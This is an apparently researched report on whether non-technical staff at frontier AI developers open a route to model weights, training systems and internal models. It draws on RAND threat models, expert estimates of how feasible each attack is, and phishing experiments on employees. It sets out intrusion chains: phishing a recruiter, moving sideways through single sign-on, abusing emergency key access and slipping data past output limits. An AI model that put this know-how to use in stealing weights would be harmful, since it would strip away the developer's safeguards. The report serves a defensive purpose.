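# Non-Technical Staff as a Way Into Frontier AI Developers: Evidence and Defences

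## What is being protected and who works around it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of their employees are non-technical staff, meaning people whose job is neither building models nor running the infrastructure behind them. They include recruiters, HR officers, accountants, lawyers, salespeople, office managers and customer support agents. Help desk staff, who get people back into their accounts when they lose a phone or forget a password, are also included because they too spend the day answering requests from people they cannot see.

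Security specialists often call non-technical staff the weakest link, reasoning that an intruder who wants a developer's models will find it easier to deceive a recruiter than to break well-defended software. How true this is depends a good deal on which of the developer's assets the intruder wants.

### Weights, training infrastructure and internal models

Developers guard the model weights most closely. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and for a large model they fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that protecting "that one file" took almost half his working time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment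 and defending them against the best attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids many of its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was selling a model called Fable 5 to the public and offering another, Mythos 5, by invitation only, because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own risk report. They differ because Anthropic runs classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, around Fable 5. A stolen copy would come without them. Developers train other safeguards into the weights themselves, but someone who has the weights can remove those with further training.

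Some researchers have doubted that leaked weights matter so much. VentureBeat quoted a Stanford policy brief that found the evidence of added risk from openly available models "quite limited", and William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was already too late to stop weights from spreading. Clinton agreed that the open models at the time were not the main worry. These doubts were about the models of 2023, and they apply less to a model that its developer has withheld because of its hacking ability.

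Weight theft takes the model itself, whereas in distillation a rival uses the service that a developer sells to train an imitation on the model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. On ai.rud.is' reading, Anthropic expects each defence against distillation to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

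The second asset is the training infrastructure, which consists of the clusters of specialised chips, the code and data that run on them, and the cloud accounts that control them. An intruder there could copy a model before it is finished, learn the methods behind it or tamper with the training. Researchers and infrastructure engineers work in these systems every day, and staff of the cloud companies that own much of the hardware work around it. Protection can come later than it is needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to put strong access controls on "training environments, code, and parameters", but only once it sees evidence of dangerous capabilities in its models.

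Internal models are those that a developer uses in-house before release, or never releases. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which it does not plan to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An intruder with a working login can question such a model and do harm without copying anything.

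Access to the weights is therefore very different from access to internal models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the controls around its weights. A second employee must approve each request for access. Only devices that the company manages and has explicitly approved can sign in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud logins last an hour, and the most sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations even when the credentials are genuine. OpenAI said in 2023 that only it and its partner Microsoft held the weights of its unreleased models. Meta undertook to limit access to people "whose job function requires" it, which a recruiter's does not. Outsiders cannot judge how well these controls hold up, because the August edition of Anthropic's report redacts caveats on six of its ten listed controls and does not identify the six.

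Office staff have much easier access to internal models than to model weights. Anthropic's employees use its models constantly, through the same chat and coding tools that customers have, and a new model usually becomes a widely used default after some days or weeks. An accounts clerk who sorts invoices with the in-house assistant may therefore be able to use a model that outsiders can't buy, without having access to its weights. Contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors also used one of its most capable models without permission in spring 2026, but they did not obtain any weights.

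### The public record on weight theft

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights. The closest case is Llama, a Meta language model whose weights leaked online in March 2023. Meta had been giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, so the leak shows little about how an intruder might get into a developer.

The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice the theft. One that does notice has commercial reasons not to disclose it. RAND, the American think tank whose security levels grade how well weights are protected against increasingly capable attackers, counted about 40 distinct ways someone could try to steal them and found evidence that attackers already use such methods. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers,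 told VentureBeat that the industry was "not on track" to protect weights against the attackers who would want them within a few years.

There is no public case of model weights being stolen, so nobody can count how many thefts began with a recruiter and how many with an engineer. Evidence on whether attackers get in through non-technical staff has to come from experiments, intrusions at other companies, and lesser incidents at AI developers.

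### Five jobs

Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The last two figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of selling shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). These are companywide totals, so they don't show how many employees have non-technical jobs. The net gain of about 4,360 people in 21 months is more than 200 a month, or about ten every working day. Each was a stranger when a recruiter interviewed them, an HR officer registered them and a help desk gave them an account.

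AI developers publish little about how their offices run. What follows is how companies of this size generally divide the work.

Recruiters cannot do their job without opening messages and files from people they have never met, including CVs, portfolios and work samples. They also follow links to candidates' personal sites and join video calls that the other side has sometimes set up. They work in email, a calendar and an applicant database, and they message researchers constantly because researchers do the interviewing.

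HR officers deal mostly with colleagues, or with people who appear to be colleagues. Typical requests are to pay a salary into a new bank account, write a letter for a landlord or record a change of name. HR officers also handle passports, contracts, medical notes and tax forms. In many companies, adding someone to the HR system also creates their login, and entering a leaving date closes it, so a false entry can have effects far outside HR.

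The accounts clerk spends the day on invoices, opening attachments from suppliers, matching them against orders in the finance system and preparing payments for someone else to approve. A supplier's notice that its bank details have changed is a routine request, but it needs the most care.

Customer support agents handle requests from people outside the company, who send screenshots and log files, complain about bills, and ask for help with accounts they can no longer open. Their ticketing tool shows customer records and often lets them issue refunds or change accounts. Many companies outsource this work, so the agents don't go through the company's own hiring checks.

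Among non-technical staff, help desk agents deal with the fewest strangers and have the most power over accounts. Employees call them about a new phone, a lost security key or a locked laptop. The agent verifies the caller's identity, then resets the password or registers the new device. Speed matters because the caller cannot work until the agent has finished.

### The terms of an intrusion

Social engineering means getting access by deceiving or pressuring a person instead of breaking software. For example, an attacker might call the help desk, pretend to be a stranded executive and demand a new password. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to steal a login or get someone to open a file. An accounts clerk might receive an overdue invoice with a link to a fake sign-in page. Voice phishing uses a phone call instead, as when a caller posing as an IT technician asks a support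 agent to read out a login code.

How much access a stolen login gives depends on how the company handles sign-in. With single sign-on, one login opens many systems, so anyone who takes over a recruiter's session in the morning can use email, chat and the applicant database until evening. Multi-factor login asks for a second proof besides the password, such as a code on a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password, but an attacker who can trick someone into giving up a password can also trick them into giving up a code. Phishing-resistant sign-in closes that gap with a security key or passkey that responds only to the genuine web address, so it will not work on a fake site. Anthropic lists hardware keys of this kind among its controls. Their weak point is replacement, because somebody has to decide whether a caller who reports a lost key is really its owner.

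A foothold is the first account or device that an intruder controls inside an organisation, such as the laptop of a recruiter who opened a malicious CV. Lateral movement is going on from there to other accounts and systems. For example, the intruder might write to an engineer from the recruiter's chat account, so that the message appears to come from a colleague. Segmentation counters this by separating systems so that access to one gives no access to another, as when the payroll system has no connection to the training cluster.

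An insider is anyone with legitimate access who causes harm, whatever the motive. Insiders can be malicious, like a salesperson who copies the customer list before leaving; bribed, like a support agent who looks up accounts for money; or planted, like someone who took the job in order to steal. They can also be deceived, like a clerk who types a password into a fake login page, or careless, like an HR officer who makes a salary spreadsheet public. Under this definition, many phishing attacks are both outside attacks and insider cases.

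Anthropic sorts insiders by access instead of motive. It calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, and its current protection standard, ASL-3, does not have to withstand them. ASL-3 would normally cover recruiters and clerks. But it also excludes state programmes that single out the company, including those that work by compromising an insider. Anthropic therefore claims to protect against a criminal gang that controls a recruiter's account, but not against an intelligence service that controls the same account. In August 2026 the company added that no frontier developer yet meets the higher bar.

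### What "weakest link" could mean

The phrase combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first, susceptibility, is that a given attempt is more likely to deceive a recruiter than an engineer. A company can test this by sending both the same message and comparing the results. The second, exposure, is that more attempts reach these staff and their jobs require them to deal with strangers. The evidence for this is a count of attempts by department, considered alongside what each job requires. The third concerns reach, meaning what an intruder can get to from the person's account. Reach depends mostly on permissions and segmentation rather than on the person, and the best guide to it is what intruders got to in real cases.

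Susceptibility (how often an attempt fools someone) and exposure (how many attempts they receive) are easy to confuse because both lead to compromised accounts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an invented example, suppose an engineer is fooled by 5% of attempts and receives ten a year, while a recruiter is fooled by only 2% but receives fifty. The engineer's chance of being fooled at least once that year is about 40%, and the recruiter's is about 64%. A company that measured clicks per message would rank the recruiter as safer, while one that counted compromised accounts would rank the engineer as safer. Real attempts are not independent, since people grow warier after a scare and attackers change their approach, but the ranking can still flip.

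How much either figure matters to a thief depends on reach. If the recruiter's account opens only the applicant database, a 64% chance of compromise is a serious privacy problem but does not threaten the weights. Training is meant to lower susceptibility, and a safer way to open strangers' files deals with exposure, but only changes to permissions and segmentation can limit reach. The help desk fits the usual picture of the weakest link least well. Its agents may be careful and take few outside calls, but an agent who can reset an engineer's login can give a convincing caller access to everything the engineer can open.

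## Threat models: how a compromised office account could lead to a model

A threat model sets out who might attack something, what resources they have and which routes are open to them. For AI developers, the starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines how someone could steal, copy or imitate a frontier model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for real cases of each attack method. They listed a method only if they found evidence of its successful use or if several experts vouched for it.

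### Attack routes, attackers and security levels

RAND groups 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, into nine categories. Four are running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, taking over an employee's credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The other five are exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI systems; eavesdropping and gaining access to networks that seem closed; gaining physical access to machines; attacking through suppliers; and human intelligence, which means recruiting or pressuring people.

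Social engineering also targets people, but RAND classifies it under compromised credentials, along with password guessing, logins that employees leave exposed, and the use of one stolen login to get another. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure through investors or partners, and access that a company's own leaders grant. A recruiter who types a password into a fake page therefore falls into a different category from one who sells it, although the intruder gets the same account. A developer has to defend against both because, in RAND's view, extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

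The experts scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic security. A vector counted as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. By that rule, taking over a recruiter's laptop would count only if something on it helped the attacker get closer to the weights.

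These scores are rounded summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks but differed widely about human intelligence operations, so the scores for bribed or planted staff deserve less confidence than those for phishing. They agreed that insiders in general are a significant risk.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defines a security level for defending against each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting training methods, keeps the same classes.

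| Level | What a system at this level can do | What one such attack has behind it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders | About ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
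| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

RAND's benchmarks don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. According to RAND, measures against insiders also help against attackers who pose as employees or control their devices. A developer worried about its recruiters' accounts therefore has reason to want SL3 even if it expects only ordinary criminals.

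### From the foothold to the asset

Few of the 38 vectors would give an intruder the weights on their own, so a real intrusion combines several. Intrusions that start in the office tend to follow the same order. The intruder deceives someone and gains a foothold, then uses single sign-on to open that person's email, chat and shared documents. RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1 because it leaves a company with fewer sign-in systems to defend, but it also lets a thief reach more with one stolen login.

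From chat and documents, an intruder can learn who runs which system, then write to those people under a colleague's name. By compromising one of them, or a system that holds stronger credentials, the intruder can reach the model itself. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Uber, in which an attacker deceived an employee, got into the company's security software and used it to run code on other machines.

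How much of this chain an intruder has to complete depends on the asset.

### Weights

An intruder with an office account is still far from the model weights. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights and 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. Recruiters and accountants have no reason to be in any of these groups, so the intruder has to use the office account to compromise someone who is, or persuade the help desk to reset that person's login.

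Even that person's password alone would not be enough, because from SL2 upwards anyone who touches the weights needs a hardware security key, either every time or whenever a short period, such as a minute, has passed since the last check. SL3 also requires a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code and a security review before any sensitive action.

The intruder also has to get the file out. RAND describes one possible limit, a monthly allowance of one gigabyte of output for each approved researcher. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years through a single account and 20 months through 50 accounts, the ceiling RAND gives as an example. But RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the file, since a thief might make do with a compressed or partial copy. Copying that much would take only two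 months through 50 accounts. Through a single account it would still take more than eight years, which gives the developer time to notice.

An attacker needs far fewer steps if someone in the office holds emergency access. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people in operations, legal departments or law enforcement may have "break glass" access for emergencies or compliance, in some cases to every relevant encryption key. This route particularly concerned RAND because it bypasses many other defences and because some of these departments lack technical skill and are easier to attack. At a developer that works this way, a lawyer's account could be more useful to a thief than most engineers' accounts. Only the SL5 benchmark bans back-up access to keys outright.

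### Training infrastructure and methods

An intruder with an office account can approach the staff who work in the training infrastructure, who outnumber those who handle the weights directly. Sometimes the intruder can find credentials without approaching anyone. RAND cites figures that 49% of employees save passwords in plain-text documents and 62% share them by text message or email. If an engineer once pasted a cloud key into a document that the whole company can read, an intruder can get the key through a recruiter's account. Segmenting the office network from the training cluster does not stop someone with a valid key unless the cluster also checks which device is using it.

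An intruder who only wants to know how a developer trains its models may be able to learn this from documents, without reaching the cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights exist in code, design documents, chat, slides for company leaders and people's heads, and some fit into a few sentences. A lawyer drafting a patent application, or a recruiter writing the job description for a specialist team, may have a good reason to know part of the method already.

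Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part asynchronously. They identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include drawing information out of people in conversation, learning it from former employees and reading it over someone's shoulder. The experts rated social engineering as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because it succeeds mainly through defenders' mistakes. The experts consistently named human intelligence as the greatest threat, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation or at a conference among the major risks.

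Ratings from twenty people are weak evidence, and they concern methods, not weights. Nobody can pass on a terabyte of weights in conversation. Stolen methods are also worth less than weights to most thieves, because using them takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal gang would have to find a buyer. The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people know the whole of a method. It slows research noticeably from the third level and severely at the top two.

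### Internal models

An attacker may need only an employee's single sign-on access to reach an internal model. If office staff can use the newest model through an in-house assistant, an intruder in a recruiter's session can use it too, without deceiving anyone else.

That access can be valuable for some time before the public has anything similar. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some employees also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

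Whether an office account gives access to any of these depends on its permissions, which outsiders rarely know. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors can query each internal model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced filters. They propose that developers give these figures to regulators in confidence, since details of access controls could help a malicious insider. Regulators could then see how far access extends beyond the research teams.

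Delaney and colleagues worry less about outside attackers because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder. This is convincing for copying, since the same controls can guard both files, but it does not apply to an intruder who only uses the model through a hijacked account. That intruder gets less than a thief would, because the model still runs on the developer's machines, where the developer can log every question and close the account. But this access may be enough for someone who wants a few days' help finding flaws in other companies' software.

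AI agents make an office account more useful to an intruder. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for instance by searching files, sending messages or running code, and it usually acts with the permissions of the person running it. An intruder in a recruiter's account could use an agent to read, in minutes instead of days, everything the recruiter can open, and the activity might look like ordinary work. The agent would not give the intruder any access the recruiter lacks. An intruder would gain much more from an agent in an engineer's account, where it may be able to change code and start training jobs.

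A compromised account can reach more when its AI tools have access to information that its user does not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access may show restricted information to people not authorised to see it, and that security staff at frontier developers are increasingly concerned about this. In the expert ranking behind *AI Security Priorities*, rules for what AI agents may do came third among the ten most important areas of work. One of the paper's co-authors runs a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents, which the paper discloses, though the ranking came from the more than 20 outside leaders and experts consulted. An assistant on an office account should never retrieve a document that its user could not open directly.

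### The arithmetic of one deceived employee

The formula that gave a recruiter's yearly chance of being fooled also applies to one deceptive message sent to *n* employees. If each is fooled with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none is fooled is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

All inputs from here on are illustrative. With 500 employees and *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 99.996%. If training halves *p* to 1%, the chance is still 99.3%. Reducing it to 50% would require a *p* of about 0.14%, or one employee in 720, well below the rates that phishing experiments on employees usually find.

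The number of people allowed to copy the weights matters more. If there were 20, an attacker who ignored the office and wrote only to them would, at the same 2% rate, deceive at least one of them 33% of the time. With 100 people, it would be 87%. This supports RAND's caps on access. It also means that an attacker who already knows the right names has less need of a recruiter.

An attacker with this foothold might face three barriers before reaching the weights, such as a hardware key, a second approver and a limit on output. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them rely on the same login system and always fail together, they count as one barrier, and the probability rises tenfold to 1%.

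The effect of training also depends on an assumption about whether each additional hijacked account gives the intruder a new chance to get past a barrier. Some barriers fail in the same way for everyone. For example, a wrong setting in the company's network lets in an intruder from any office account, so a second hijacked account adds nothing. Other barriers differ for each account, as when each hijacked employee has a different colleague whom the intruder can try to persuade.

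| Illustrative case, 500 employees | Overall chance if barriers fail alike for every account | Overall chance if every account is a new try |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2%, three barriers that each fail 10% of the time | 0.100% | 1.0% |
| Training halves *p* to 1% | 0.099% | 0.5% |
| One barrier improves and fails only 5% of the time | 0.050% | 0.5% |
| The company adds a fourth barrier that fails 10% of the time | 0.010% | 0.1% |
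| Two of the three barriers share a login and fail together | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a barrier that fails for one account fails for all of them, halving the click rate does almost nothing, while improving one barrier halves the risk. If each account gives the attacker an independent chance, the two measures are equally good. Training therefore has some value, since ten hijacked accounts are worse than five. But to match the benefit of a fourth barrier, training would have to cut *p* from 2% to 0.2% if the chances are independent, and it could not realistically match it if the barriers fail together. For protecting weights, the barriers beyond a compromised account therefore matter more than how many people click. The urgent priorities that RAND (2024) set for frontier developers are consistent with this. They include giving fewer people access, keeping fewer copies, hardening the interfaces to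 the weights and having several layers of defence. Teaching staff to spot phishing is not on that list, although it is part of the benchmarks from SL2 upwards.

The result is different for internal models. If employees can open the in-house assistant through single sign-on with no further check, the attacker's chance of reaching the model equals the chance of gaining a foothold, 99.996% in the example. Adding one barrier that fails 10% of the time lowers it to about 10%. Phishing-resistant sign-in acts earlier, by preventing the attacker from gaining access through most of the employees they deceive.

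Independence is the most doubtful assumption here. Employees talk to each other, and one who reports a suspicious message may protect the rest, so the real chance of a foothold is lower than the formula gives for the same average *p*. For barriers, assuming independence usually makes the risk look too low, because they share administrators, suppliers and login systems, so several can fail at once. To address this, RAND defines independent layers as ones that should hold even if every other layer has completely failed, and asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed 10% of the time, eight independent layers would let through one attack in 100 million, but that figure isn't credible because something common to all eight would fail far more often.

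Patient attackers can also try repeatedly. If each campaign has a 0.1% chance of reaching the weights, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of 50 independent campaigns will succeed. If each has a 1% chance, the figure for barriers that share a login, that rises to about 39%.

None of these figures estimates the risk at a real developer, because nobody outside knows how often the barriers fail. RAND's feasibility scores rank attacks from 1 to 5 and give little information about frequency. They also apply to a company with basic security, and a frontier developer should have better. If each barrier failed half the time instead of a tenth of the time, three barriers would let through 12.5% of intrusions instead of 0.1%. Finding out which figure is closer would take repeated tests in which a hired team starts from an ordinary office account and tries to reach the weights, and developers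 do not appear to have published results from any such tests.

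## Phishing experiments on employees: who is deceived and what training changes

Many employers test their staff by sending them harmless phishing messages. An employee who clicks the link usually lands on a page that explains the mistake, and the company records the click. Researchers have used these exercises to study tens of thousands of people during their normal work. The exercises measure how easily employees are deceived, but not how often attackers target them or what an attacker could access through them.

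### Clicks by job

The security company F-Secure sent one of four phishing emails to each of 82,402 people in four organisations. Two of these had separate departments for IT and for DevOps, the engineers who build and run a company's software systems. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) reports that in one of the two, 26% of DevOps staff and 24% of IT staff clicked, compared with 25% of the whole organisation. In the other, 30% of DevOps staff and 21% of IT staff clicked, compared with 11% overall. At an AI developer, people in comparable jobs hold the credentials for the training clusters, so a click from one of them is much more useful to an intruder than a click from a recruiter.

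The technical departments were not especially good at reporting the email as suspicious either. In one organisation, IT ranked third and DevOps sixth among nine departments. In the other, DevOps ranked twelfth and IT fifteenth out of sixteen. Yet technical staff were more likely than their colleagues to say they had noticed phishing emails in the past. Connor suggests that they either receive more phishing emails or think they are better at spotting them.

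In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich describe a 15-month experiment in which a company in logistics, transport and finance sent eight phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. They sorted the employees into three groups by computer use: office workers who use computers all day, staff such as shop workers who mostly use one specialised program, and people such as team leaders in the field who rarely need a computer. The specialised users clicked most, and most often went on to a dangerous action such as entering a password or allowing code in an attachment to run. The other two groups did not differ significantly, so the type of computer work predicted clicking better than the amount.

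This result does not show whether accountants are easier to deceive than engineers, because the office group included both accountants and IT staff. It may be more relevant to customer support agents, who, like the shop workers, often spend the day in a single tool. The shop workers were also the least likely to report a phishing email.

A third experiment gives a finer breakdown by role. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent one message to each of 9,129 employees of a large public university. GPT-4 wrote about half of the messages and a communications professional wrote the rest, and the two sets had similar success overall. The table gives results for six of the study's nine roles.

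| Role | People | Clicked the link | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR and payroll | 42 | 6 (14.3%) | 1 (2.4%) |
| Student jobs | 3,193 | 449 (14.1%) | 216 (6.8%) |
| IT and information security | 201 | 27 (13.4%) | 10 (5.0%) |
| Finance | 202 | 26 (12.9%) | 11 (5.4%) |
| Faculty and research | 1,875 | 217 (11.6%) | 88 (4.7%) |
| Administration and leadership | 408 | 45 (11.0%) | 21 (5.1%) |
| All employees | 9,129 | 1,052 (11.5%) | 463 (5.1%) |

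HR and payroll had the highest click rate of any role, but only six of 42 people clicked, too few to confirm the usual view of non-technical staff. If one of the six had not clicked, the rate would have been 11.9%, below both IT and finance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 28%, which includes the rate of every other role. Finance and IT also differ by only one click.

The ranking also depends on whether clicking or entering data counts as failure. HR and payroll ranked highest of the nine roles for clicking but lowest for entering data, the step that would have given an attacker a login. Across the university, fewer than half of those who clicked entered data. Some people open a suspicious link to see where it leads, so click counts include people the message did not fool.

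Differences in click rates are generally hard to detect in small departments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between click rates of 10% and 15%, a company would need to send a message to about 680 people in each group, and few companies have that many recruiters. The 19-point gap F-Secure found between DevOps and the rest of one organisation is much less likely to be due to chance, unless the department was tiny, but it appeared in only one of the two organisations. Together, the three experiments give no good reason to think that recruiters or accountants are easier to deceive than engineers.

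### How much depends on the message

The experiments also got different results because they used different lures, the stories that phishing messages tell. At the university, click rates varied more by lure (4.7% to 21.5%) than by role (8.5% to 14.3%).

The widest range of click rates comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system whose staff include HR, finance and IT workers as well as doctors and nurses. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the responses of 19,789 employees to ten lures during 2023. A message asking people to reset a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 18.6% for a notice of a traffic ticket, 27.7% for a message about the dress code and 30.8% for one about a change in vacation policy. Lures about shared documents, benefits enrolment and building evacuation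 plans each drew clicks from between 7% and 11%.

F-Secure's most successful email also posed as a message from HR about annual leave. Messages like these work because they concern everyone and seem to come from a department with a reason to write to everyone. An engineer who would never answer a job offer from a stranger may still want to check that their holiday is unaffected. An attacker may therefore need only HR's name, without having to deceive anyone who works there.

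Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, measured the effect of the lure more systematically at an American financial technology firm. They used the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST that rates a message by how many visible warning signs it contains, such as spelling mistakes or an odd address, and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Members of the firm's security staff rated 19 messages, and each of 12,511 employees received one of them. Messages rated easy to spot drew clicks from 7.0% of recipients, and those rated hard to spot drew clicks from 15.0%. The difference is clear across the firm, but the ratings explain under 1% of the variation in who clicked, so they are little use for predicting whether a particular employee will click.

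How well a lure fits the recipient's work matters when comparing jobs, because a story that is plausible to one employee may look absurd to another. Recruiters routinely receive unsolicited CVs, and accounts clerks routinely receive notices of new bank details. The lures at UC San Diego Health and at the university were meant for employees in general and included neither. The experiments therefore show how recruiters react to general messages, such as news about the dress code, but not to the messages they have to open to do their jobs.

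The university's most successful lure was also the one that most resembled an attack on an AI developer. It appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development, as if an intruder had taken over the supervisor's account. Of those who received it, 21.5% clicked and 10.9% entered data. For a job offer from an unknown colleague, the rates were 4.7% and 1.1%, perhaps because job offers are the university's most common real phishing scam and staff have learned to recognise them.

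An intruder attempting lateral movement would send a similar message. The university marks email from outside as external, so a message from a colleague's account arrives without that label. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. On average, they rated the internal address 4.77 out of 5 as a reason for trusting the message. Supervisors were somewhat more careful than other staff with requests from their own bosses, but 19% still clicked.

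A company's click rate means little on its own because it depends so much on the lure. Dameff and Mirian (2025), who were both involved in the San Diego trial, write in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A security team that sends a vacation-policy message in January and a password message in June will see its click rate fall sharply whether or not anyone has learned anything. To measure the effect of training, a company has to send the same messages at the same time to trained and untrained employees.

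### What training changes

Companies commonly train staff against phishing with a mandatory annual online course and with embedded training, in which clicking on a simulated phishing message opens a teaching page. The theory behind embedded training is that people learn best just after a mistake.

The San Diego trial tested embedded training against a control group. UC San Diego Health randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 people and sent everyone one simulated phishing message a month for eight months. When they clicked, two groups saw a page of written advice and two went through an interactive exercise with questions. In each pair, one group received general advice and the other received advice about the message they had clicked. The control group saw only an error page. Subgroups received the messages in different orders, which let the researchers separate the effect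 of training from differences in how easy the messages were to recognise.

The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for lure, month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that the odds of a click were 9.5% lower for trained staff, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. Training probably does help, but its effect is small compared with the difference between lures.

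| Lure at UC San Diego Health | Clicked, no training | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

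The annual course did no better. All staff had to take it, so Ho and colleagues compared people who had just finished it with people who had taken it months before or were overdue. They found no significant relationship between time since the course and the likelihood of clicking.

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The earlier formula for repeated attempts would give about 66% for eight messages at the average click rate of 12.7%, if everyone were equally likely to click. The shortfall suggests that some people clicked repeatedly while others rarely did. Still, hundreds of employees who had avoided the first seven messages clicked on the eighth.

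The earlier ETH experiment gave a less favourable result for training. The company randomly assigned half of the participants to see an optional teaching page after failing a phishing test. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, against 647 in the untrained half. In a later survey of a sample of staff, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a security system that had just stopped a real attack, but this explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey.

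Rozema and Davis trained employees before testing them, whether or not they had ever clicked on a phishing message. One group watched lecture videos and took a quiz, a second watched the videos and then practised on sample phishing messages, and a control group had no training until after the test. Training made no significant difference to clicks or reports. The evidence of no effect is weaker than the study's size suggests, because the control group was small: the firm had to train most of its staff to meet its legal obligations. In an earlier poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) stated that interactive training raised reporting by 37% in a sample of about 4,000. The larger study found no significant gain.

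Embedded training probably does so little because few employees see it each month and most sessions go unfinished. In a typical month at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of recipients clicked, so the other 90% got no training from the exercise. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

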